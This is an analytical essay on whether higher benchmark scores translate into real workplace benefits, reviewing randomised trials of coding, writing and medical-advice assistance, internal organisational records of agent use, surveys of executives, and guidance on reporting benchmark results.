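Benefit transfer requires a higher-scoring model to help people more than a lower-scoring one, and only studies of people using models can show whether it does. The strongest studies randomly assign who may use the model, or on which tasks, so that access to it is the only systematic difference between the two groups. Most of these experiments compare work done with a model to work done without one, which shows whether the model helped but not whether a higher-scoring model helps more.

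### The same kind of users with two models

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had online workers use a chatbot to help answer 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They randomly assigned each of the 650 workers in the main study to either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and paid a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer. They also tested each model alone on the same questions.

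On its own, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. People were also more accurate with GPT-4o than with Llama, but only by 9 points when they took the questions straight to the chatbot and by 5 when they tried to answer on their own first.

Some shrinkage is to be expected whenever people can overrule a model. Suppose *m* is the share of the model's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that users keep, and *c* the share of wrong answers that users manage to correct. Their success rate is then

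*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *c*,

and a lead of *d* points between two models becomes *d* × (*a* − *c*), if people treat both models alike. When users keep 90% of right answers and correct 30% of wrong ones, a 25-point lead becomes 15 points. If they correct 70% of wrong answers, it becomes 5. The lead therefore shrinks when users are good at catching errors as well as when they reject good answers, and only the second of these is a loss.

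Many of ChatBench's users also gave the model only part of the question. On mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Across questions, GPT-4o's own accuracy had a correlation of only about 0.45 with the accuracy of the people using it. Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would have been around 0.9 if people had done exactly as well as the model.

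The format of the benchmark made the mismatch worse. Many leaderboards make the model reply with a single letter, and accuracy measured that way differed from users' accuracy by 21 points on average. When the model could answer in its own words, the difference was 10 points. A buyer could therefore predict performance better by testing a model the way staff will use it. However, exam questions with one right answer are very different from office work, and both models are now old.

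### Coding

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early experiment in which programmers had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, took less than half as long as the others. But the task was much like a benchmark item, since it was self-contained and came with automatic tests, and models had probably seen many similar programs in training.

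*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic trial, which METR ran with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each one. When it was, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

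The tasks took 19% longer when AI was available. The developers had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most said they had made major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, and they complained that the model lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. The trial was too small to establish how much each of these factors contributed to the slowdown.

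Field experiments gave a much more favourable result. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Developers who adopted the tool completed 26% more pull requests (proposed code changes) per week.

| | Becker and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
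| People | 16 experts on their own projects | 4,867 company developers, from new recruits to managers |
| Tool | Mostly chat and agents, early 2025 | Code completion, 2022–2023 |
| What chance decided | Which tasks could involve AI | Who got access, or got it first |
| Outcome | Time per task | Pull requests per week |
| Effect | 19% more time | 26% more pull requests |
| 95% interval | 2% to 39% | 6% to 46% |

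#### How both results can be true

At Microsoft, newer developers completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot, while longer-serving developers completed 13% more. The estimates are noisy, and the gap could be due to chance. But it fits the finding that Becker's developers, who knew their code extremely well, lost the most time on the most familiar tasks. A developer who already knows which line to change gains little from a suggestion and still has to read it.

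The studies also measured different outcomes. In the METR trial, Becker and colleagues defined the tasks before randomly assigning whether developers could use AI on each one, so the model couldn't affect what counted as a task. A count of pull requests, by contrast, can rise because people do more work or because they split the same work into smaller pieces. When developers in the METR trial could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work but took 19% longer to finish the tasks. Measuring output in lines would therefore have shown a large gain.

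Cui and colleagues checked for signs of worse code. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, which suggests that developers weren't just submitting more low-quality changes. But at Accenture, the share of code that compiled successfully fell by about 17%. The 26% estimate is an average of three very uncertain results, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant by itself.

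The 26% applies to developers who adopted Copilot because the experiment gave them the chance, but many developers who were offered it never tried it. Microsoft had to send two reminder emails before 40% of invited developers signed up. A manager deciding whether to buy licences therefore needs to know the effect of offering the tool. In the early months at Microsoft and Accenture, offering it raised pull requests by only about 5%, a result compatible with no effect.

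#### The follow-up

The tools in both studies are now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a new experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the ten returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

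METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but considers its own data very weak evidence of how much. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to put up with the inconvenience.

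Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, or 27% across all ten. If the developer submits only the first six to an experiment, the researchers would measure a saving of 5%, however carefully they randomise the tasks.

Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speedup of about 20%. Its assumptions were deliberately chosen to favour a large speedup, so the figure shows how much selection might have lowered the measured speedup and isn't a best estimate.

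### Whether people catch bad plans

A plan lets people correct a model before it does the work. Many coding agents now have a plan mode, in which the agent asks questions, proposes steps and waits for approval. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, built one for spreadsheets, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each of 24 people did two similar tasks, one with the plan mode and one with an ordinary agent. The tasks included making a household budget and choosing a holiday from a large table of destinations.

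The finished workbooks were similar with and without the plan mode. People took 10.4 minutes on average with it and 8.8 without it, but they spent fewer rounds correcting the result when they used it. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and these answers supplied 44% of the requirements they gave it. Without the plan mode, people stated 41% of their requirements only after seeing the agent edit the spreadsheet.

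Participants preferred the plan mode and liked being able to edit the plan, but only 10 of the 24 did. The others may have had no reason to, since the researchers hadn't planted any mistakes. The researchers compared workbooks by counting features such as tables and charts, without grading the contents, so the study can't show whether planning prevented errors. The researchers all work at Microsoft, which has since added the plan mode to Excel.

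In an experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans had a deliberate fault, which was a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps, and the drafts based on them had the same faults. Reviewers judged the faulty work less accurately than the sound work, although they knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus.

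The researchers also tested whether a question could make people more careful. One group had to say what the model had assumed in a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". The group that looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback, and the group that considered changes gave the least accurate. Only the difference between those two was statistically significant, so neither question was clearly better than clicking "Proceed". People nevertheless rated the question about changes as more helpful.

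A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, reversed the order. Looking for assumptions appeared to halve the odds of accurate feedback compared with clicking "Proceed". The adjustment also made faulty work look easier to judge than sound work, and more open-minded people look less accurate. Yet Ghosh and colleagues describe the two orders as consistent. These results would make sense if the adjusted analysis had accidentally predicted inaccurate rather than accurate feedback. In that case, looking for assumptions helped a good deal, but until somebody checks how the feedback was coded, the experiment is poor evidence for or against the questions.

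#### A flaw hidden by a good result

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues gave 20 professionals at a technology company a test that a large company had used to hire data scientists. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The data didn't record who had left, and the instructions said so.

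Given the instructions alone, the agent made up a rule for which employees counted as having left, based on measurements such as their working patterns. It then used the same measurements to "predict" the result of its own rule. The accuracy was around 90% or higher, but this was no evidence that the model could predict who would really leave. Of the 15 people who got as far as a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw without noticing it, including four experts in data analysis.

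People who left more to the agent finished more of the task but could explain less of what it had done. Those who understood their work best had completed about 30% of the required parts, compared with 76% for the rest. Two designers submitted everything the task required but could not answer any of the questions about how their model worked.

Experts understood more on average, but not when they delegated heavily. One expert handed the job to several agents and ran out of time before reading the result. People who had said beforehand that they trusted AI were much more confident in their output, but it wasn't measurably better.

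The participants were no better at catching this kind of error when they reviewed a finished analysis without AI. Most spotted mistakes visible in the text, such as leaving out everyone who hadn't adopted a software tool, but hardly anyone caught mistakes that required comparing a claim with the numbers behind it. Nobody objected to a passage that explained what a negative correlation meant, even though the correlation was −0.005, which is effectively zero.

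This was a small study of one task, chosen because the agent tends to get it wrong. Applicants had originally had several days to do it. Nobody did the main task without AI, so the study doesn't show whether the agent made the work better or worse overall. But it shows that an approval step offers little protection when the reviewer has to reconstruct the analysis to find the fault. An insurer could give its reviewers a specific check, such as whether the model had access to information that wouldn't exist at the time of a real prediction.

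### Explanations that people have to act on

In the best-known trial of explanations, Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten. The participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a family doctor. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home.

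When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using those models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, compared with 47% for the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so at most 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

The conversations show that accuracy fell at two stages. First, many people described their symptoms incompletely. One, whose scenario involved gallstones, reported stomach pain after a takeaway but not where the pain was, and the model suggested indigestion. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, about 30 points below its score when working alone. Accuracy then fell by roughly another 30 points because people left the right condition out of their final answers. They had to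 choose among several suggestions and often couldn't tell which was best.

#### Simulated users

Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated users identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users did, and their results didn't predict where people would fail. A model playing a patient probably describes symptoms more fully than a person does and recognises the right answer more easily.

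Training simulated users on real conversations may make them more useful. When Chang and colleagues did this with part of the ChatBench data, the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy on new questions rose by 0.22 to 0.26. A firm that wants to test a model with simulated staff would therefore benefit from collecting transcripts from its real staff first. It would still need some results from real people to check the simulation.

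#### From patients to employees

The Oxford trial is only indirect evidence about office work. Its participants were members of the public acting out symptoms they didn't have, whereas employees usually know their field and can tell when an explanation doesn't fit the facts. Employees can also check the file, ask a colleague or return to the question later. Daily users may learn what information to give a model. The models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the relevant details from users.

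The result is more relevant when employees ask about something outside their own field, as when a manager asks about employment law. She may not know which facts matter, and a list of four possible rules would leave her with the same problem as the patients. A test of this kind of use should give an employee the facts and let them decide what to tell the model.

### Email, meetings and documents

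*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest workplace trial of writing and summarising, which tested Microsoft 365 Copilot soon after its release. Copilot could summarise long email threads and meetings, draft replies and write documents. The researchers followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months between September 2023 and October 2024. Half the workers received a Copilot licence. The researchers measured activity in Microsoft's programs but couldn't see what people wrote.

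Before the trial, people spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Copilot cut this by 3.6 hours, or 31%, for those who used it in at least half the weeks. They also dealt with email in longer blocks, which freed up about four more hours a week for uninterrupted work. There was weaker evidence that they finished documents 5% to 25% faster. Across everyone who got a licence, including people who hardly used it, the saving on email was 1.3 hours a week, or about 11%.

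Time spent in meetings didn't change, although people used Copilot more during meetings than for anything else. An employee can decide alone to read a summary instead of a long email thread, but usually can't shorten a meeting or skip it without her colleagues' agreement. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a related study of over 6,000 workers at 56 firms, suggests another reason. Better notes may make meetings more useful, so people move more work into them. The study found as many firms where meeting time rose significantly as firms where it fell.

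A better summarising score might therefore have had no effect on meeting time. The summaries could still have been valuable, for example by helping people remember what they had agreed to do, but the trial didn't measure that. It also didn't measure the quality of the quicker emails or what people did with the time they saved. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells the product.

Use of Copilot varied widely between firms. The average licence holder used it in 6% of weeks at the firm that used it least, and in 75% at the firm that used it most. The firm people worked for explained about a quarter of the variation in use, more than twice as much as their previous habits with email, meetings and documents. All the firms had bought the same product, so a benchmark score couldn't have predicted these differences. Training and management may explain some of them, but the researchers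 had no data on either.

### How much better models would help

People who expect much larger benefits from current models have a reasonable case. The developers in Becker's trial rejected most suggestions from Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and a model that is right more often would waste less of their time. The ten developers who returned for METR's follow-up went from slower with AI to probably faster within about a year. The improvement may be larger than measured, because the follow-up lacked the people and tasks most likely to benefit. None of the trials described here used the strongest models of late 2026.

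Better models should also help with incomplete requests, because they can search a company's files or ask for what is missing. The spreadsheet users answered nearly nine in ten of the agent's questions, so people seem willing to cooperate. However, whether a model asks depends on the product's design as well as the model's ability. Kumar and colleagues used the same model in both modes, and it got far more information from users in advance when they instructed it to ask.

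Checking limits how much time a more accurate model can save. In the earlier example of the insurer, Heron's drafts took 6 minutes to read and each bad one took 20 minutes to redo. If the share of usable drafts rose from 58% to 95%, the average time per request would fall from 14.4 minutes to 7. Even if every draft were usable, staff would still spend 6 minutes per request reading them, and only shorter drafts or less checking could reduce that time.

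Checking less is risky if people's vigilance drops faster than the model improves. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 20 of every 100 reports and staff catch half of them, so ten bad reports get through. A newer model makes mistakes in only ten, but staff trust it more and catch just two, so eight get through. The model's errors have halved, but the firm's have fallen by only a fifth. The trials don't show how often this happens. But in Ma's study, people who trusted AI more were more confident without producing better work, and the problem would start with that kind of confidence.

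A model that does the whole job without supervision avoids most of these losses, since nobody has to write several prompts, review drafts or choose between suggestions. The benefit then depends mainly on whether the finished work is acceptable and how serious its mistakes are. For such jobs, a test with realistic tasks and strict scoring may predict the benefit quite well.

A firm could avoid METR's selection problem by assigning two models with different benchmark scores at random, instead of making some staff work without AI, and recording how long the work takes and how good it is. Few people would refuse to take part, and the result would show whether the higher-scoring model was more useful at that firm. The experiment would have to be large. Becker's 246 tasks gave a margin of error of about 18 points either way, and two good models will probably differ by less. If the firm's tasks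 varied as much, reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 3,400 tasks, which is feasible for a large customer service department but not for a team of ten.

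## Results recorded inside organisations

Many organisations keep some record of what happened when their staff used a model, though few will run an experiment with thousands of tasks. These records come from actual work, which tests can only imitate. But nobody randomly assigned the model to staff or tasks, so an improvement could come from a better model, more practised users or a different choice of tasks.

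### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report, covers the coding agents that the company's researchers use. In October the agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

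According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI agent classified the results of researchers' sessions, and the success rates left out every task whose outcome was uncertain. Task lengths were also estimates. OpenAI has since updated its method, but any estimate of this kind has to deal with unclear outcomes. If a third of the tasks had unclear outcomes and the agents succeeded on 46% of the rest, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%.

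It is usually easier to tell whether a program runs than whether a research idea was good. Leaving out the unclear cases therefore probably makes checkable work overrepresented in the record, as it is in benchmarks. The classifier may also overcount successes. When the Center for AI Safety tried a judge model on freelance projects, the model passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did.

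The success rate also depends heavily on whether tasks that needed human help count as successes. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% that agents completed alone would be less than half of all successes, so the total success rate, including tasks completed with help, would be over 70%. A firm that wants to leave agents running overnight needs the lower figure, but the higher one may matter more if staff will be watching.

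### One score for technical work

OpenAI also estimated how often the agents succeeded without help between August 1 and October 18. The estimate was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model and delivering its answers to users).

Suppose one team's requests are 80% monitoring and 20% serving code, and another team has the opposite mix. The agents' expected success rate is

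0.8 × 79 + 0.2 × 25 ≈ 68%

for the first team and 36% for the second. Both teams work at the same company and use the same agents, so no single "coding" score could describe how well the agents work for both. A benchmark made of bug reports from public projects might not match either of them.

Part of the 54-point gap may reflect differences between the tasks rather than skill. Monitoring tasks could be shorter on average. They may also be easier to get right by default, because an agent that always reports "no problem" is correct whenever the run is healthy. A buyer would therefore want to know how many of the real problems the agent caught.

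A change in the mix of requests can also change success rates over time. If a lab's requests shifted from the second team's mix to the first's, its success rate would rise from 36% to 68% even if the agents didn't improve. Better models surely contributed to the doubling from 23% to 46%, but OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so we can't tell from the record how much of the increase is due to better models.

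### Shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses these records to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in company records with the length implied by their benchmark scores. The benchmark length was 33 times the length from OpenAI's records and 41 times the length from Google's.

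The comparison is rough because Naam estimated the benchmark lengths from the models' scores on a general index. It also depends heavily on the choice of 80%. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in the success rate corresponds to a very large change in task length. If the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task doubles in length, OpenAI's rates of 46% at about three hours and 35% at about six imply 50% success at 2.4 hours, but 80% only at about 17 minutes.

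Some requests in a real lab are also impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, and benchmark builders try to remove such items. If one request in ten cannot be completed, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. These requests make the agents look worse than they are, but they are also a real difference between tests and work. The records are good evidence that level transfer fails here, though the figure of 33 is much less certain.

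### Records that measure something else

Anthropic's figures for similar work aren't comparable to OpenAI's. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from below 1% six months earlier. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The 26% is a share of all the work, weighted by how long it would take people, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Anthropic's figure also relies partly on ratings by Claude.

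METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. It also measures progress by benchmark scores, so it can't show whether those scores predict useful work.

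Other records only measure activity. Johnston and colleagues report that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role produced 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but token counts don't measure whether their contracts got better. OpenAI's researchers seem to value their agents. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep them. But in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

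### Copilot in the British civil service

The UK's Department for Business and Trade recorded results from more ordinary office work. From October to December 2024, it gave staff 1,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, about 70% of them to volunteers. The department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), based its main measure on diaries in which staff listed every task they had used Copilot for in one week, how long each task took, and their estimate of how long it would have taken without Copilot.

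The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Another analyst graded the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot. The table compares the two measures. Its first row covers both the research summaries from the diaries and the summaries of two reports from the set tasks.

| Task | Time saved per task, diaries | Time saved, set tasks | Accuracy with and without Copilot | Quality with and without Copilot |
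|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 48 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.0 and 2.5 | 4.0 and 3.0 |
| Emails | 12 minutes | 13 seconds | 4.3 and 4.0 | 4.7 and 3.5 |
| Spreadsheet analysis | 36 minutes | 4 minutes lost | 1.5 and 2.7 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Slides | None | 8 minutes | 1.5 and 5.0 | 1.0 and 2.0 |

The department was too generous in concluding that the set tasks showed similar trends to the diaries and that bias had probably had little effect on the reported savings. The two measures disagree about spreadsheets and slides, and they agree about emails only in that both savings are small. The diaries' 12-minute saving on emails is longer than people without Copilot took to write the whole email in the set task. But each figure for the set tasks averages only two or three people, so these disagreements don't discredit the diaries.

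#### Why the two measures differ

In the diary week, people used Copilot when they thought it would help, whereas everyone in the observed sessions had to do the same tasks. The diaries therefore tend to leave out spreadsheets that an experienced analyst would have done without Copilot. Their estimates of time saved also depend on guesses about how long the work would have taken without it. Developers in METR's randomised trial made the same kind of guess and were wrong about whether AI had saved them time.

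The evaluators tried to correct for wasted and additional work. If somebody didn't use Copilot's output, or did a task only because Copilot was available, they counted the time spent on it as a loss. For example, if an analysis took one hour with Copilot and would have taken four without, it counted as three hours saved if the analyst had to do it anyway, but as one hour lost if she did it only because she had Copilot. This adjustment cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 hours. It is reasonable for measuring time, but an additional analysis may still have been worth having.

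The observed sessions also included a measure of the quality of the finished work. People with Copilot made their slides eight minutes faster, but the slides were much less accurate, so measuring time alone would have made the result look like a success.

#### The 26-minute figure

The Department for Business and Trade's pilot was part of a larger trial covering 20,000 licences at 12 organisations (Government Digital Service, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025). The trial's best-known result is a saving of 26 minutes a day, or nearly two weeks a year (Horton, *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2025). Civil servants reported this figure themselves (BABL AI, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*, 2025).

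Press coverage of the smaller evaluation gave nearly the opposite impression. TechRepublic reported no evidence of productivity gains in the headline of *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. Yet the time savings in the two evaluations are almost the same. Multiplying the adjusted saving for each kind of task in the department's diaries by the number of times people recorded that task gives about 612 hours for 300 people, or about two hours each for the week and 24 minutes per working day.

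The evaluators collected little data on productivity because it wasn't one of their main aims, so they did not establish that it stayed flat. Some staff said they used the time saved for more valuable work, and others mentioned training or a lunchtime walk. The evaluators warned against comparing their findings with other departments' because the methods differed. Only 32% of licence holders returned usable diaries, and keen users may have been more likely to do so.

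A saving of two hours a week is plausible, because the large randomised trial of Copilot found a saving of 1.3 hours a week on email alone. The agreement between the two government figures is weaker evidence, because both rely on people's own estimates. The savings in the larger government trial probably came mostly from text and meetings. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* reports an adoption rate of 71% in Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and messages, compared with 24% in PowerPoint and 23% in Excel.

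The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 users and a comparison group of staff without licences, and analysed the difference statistically. This analysis can adjust for what the department knows about its staff, such as their grade, but not for everything that might make one person more eager to use Copilot than another.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

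The best-known figure on returns comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group associated with MIT. The report stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, which news reports often turned into "95% of pilots fail". The researchers had reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at industry conferences.

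The report says that 60% of organisations had evaluated an AI tool built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. The other 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Of the organisations that did, 25% (5 ÷ 20) succeeded. Many more organisations, about 40%, had deployed general chatbots.

The definition of success was demanding but vague. Users or executives had to describe a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved everyone ten minutes a day might not qualify, and a company that had never measured the effect could easily count as having none. The report describes its figures as only directionally accurate because they came from interviews, not company accounts.

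Critics such as Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, objected that the report didn't show how its evidence led to the 95%. The sample was also small and not random. If the 5% came from the 52 organisations, it would represent about three of them, and even a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate from 1% to 16%. Project NANDA also develops technology for networks of AI agents, and the report recommends agents that remember and learn, so the group had an interest in concluding that existing tools fall short.

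The report attributes the failures mainly to tools that didn't retain feedback or fit into the way people worked. Standard benchmarks rarely test either, since the model usually starts each item afresh.

### What executives report

A survey with a much better sample produced similar, though less dramatic, results. For *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper from February 2026, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives at firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

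These are executives' judgements, and the three years include a long period when models were far weaker than they are now. An executive would also struggle to notice a small effect. The civil servants' 26 minutes a day is nearly 6% of their working time. If a fifth of a firm's staff saved that much, and half of the saved time went into additional output, the firm's output would rise by

0.06 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6%.

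Ordinary year-to-year changes in sales would hide a gain of that size, so most of the executives could be right that they had seen no effect, even if the civil servants were right about their 26 minutes.

### Organisational change as the limit

The gap between capable models and modest returns is central to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay by the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do.

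In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned the factory so that each machine could have its own motor, which took decades. An insurer that gives its claims staff a chatbot but keeps every form and approval step may likewise gain little until it redesigns its claims process.

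The Copilot trials support part of this view, since staff use of the same product differed greatly between firms. OpenAI's records are evidence against a strong version of it. The company's researchers are skilled, strongly encouraged to use agents, and have almost every other organisational advantage, yet agents working alone still failed to complete more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Better agents would help these researchers immediately, without any reorganisation. In an ordinary firm, staff may use so little of what current models can do that a better model would change little.

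Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. If they are right, benchmarks made of checkable tasks will become worse guides to open-ended work as scores rise, and the slowness of organisations won't fully explain weak returns.

### Whether a weak return counts against a benchmark

A poor return is evidence against the claim that a high score will make a firm more productive. It is much weaker evidence that the benchmark measured the wrong thing, because a firm can fail to benefit from a good model for many other reasons. Staff may not use the model, it may lack access to the right files, or the time it saves may be lost to other activities.

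Suppose that 80% of firms would see no measurable return even if the model were as good at their work as its score suggests, and that 95% would see none if the score were badly misleading. A buyer who thinks the two possibilities equally likely then learns that one firm got no return. The probability that the score is misleading rises only to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

A good return is stronger evidence, since on these figures it is four times as likely if the score is sound as if it is not. The return could still come mostly from other improvements, such as the firm tidying its records before connecting them to the model.

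Why a project failed is much more informative than the fact that it failed. An insurer that abandons a letter-writing pilot could ask experienced staff to grade a random sample of the model's drafts, including unused ones. If the model scored 85% on a letter-writing test but only 40% of the drafts are good enough to send, the test was a poor guide to the insurer's letters. If 85% of the drafts are good enough but staff rarely opened the tool, a different benchmark would not have prevented the failure.

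## How to word a claim that rests on a few tasks

To judge how widely a claim about a model applies, a reader needs to know which tasks, people and conditions it is based on. Papers that introduce benchmarks often leave out some of these details.

### What benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark for language models. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189, and a small language model narrowed those to 522. A team of 29 experts chose the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the review's percentages are approximate.

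About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimated uncertainty when comparing results.

Many benchmark builders chose items because they were easy to get. About 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on readily available datasets, and another 27% relied on them in part. This can subtly bias a test. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

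Only 7% of the benchmarks relied entirely on random sampling, and even then the builders had already chosen the kind of task to sample from.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight parts. It asks builders to:

- define the ability and list what the test leaves out
- stop unrelated difficulties, such as a strict answer format, from affecting the score
- choose representative items
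- explain any reuse of older data
- check whether models have already seen the answers
- report uncertainty
- analyse the errors
- explain why the test is relevant to real use.

They tried the checklist on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and judged the benchmark generally valid as a test of such problems. Their main reservation was about treating results on "math problems" as evidence of "logical reasoning". A claim about enterprise use that rests on four task families depends on a similar inference.

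The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out the newer office tests and most benchmarks that companies publish themselves. I doubt those are much better on average, but I can't tell from the review.

### Official guidance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a voluntary draft guide in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to Smith's summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the guide advises evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures what they care about directly or only by proxy, give confidence intervals, and avoid generalising beyond what the benchmark was meant to cover.

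Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) proposes adding to the draft's section on qualified claims that a claim should also specify whether a person will check the model's work. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist an employee but not to work alone.

The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to run each task several times, because a single run doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. Suppose two agents both succeed 70% of the time. One always fails the same 30 tasks out of 100, so a firm can give those tasks to people. The other fails a different 30 each time, so the firm has to check everything.

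In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, built on NIST's draft. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to test models under conditions close to actual use and to check automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. It warns that automatic scoring can push evaluators towards abilities that are easy to score by machine. The document does not cover how to interpret results, so it helps evaluators collect the facts for a careful claim but does not explain how to write one.

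According to the same document, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity. That rule is in the code's safety and security chapter, so it is unlikely to affect a supplier's claims about office productivity.

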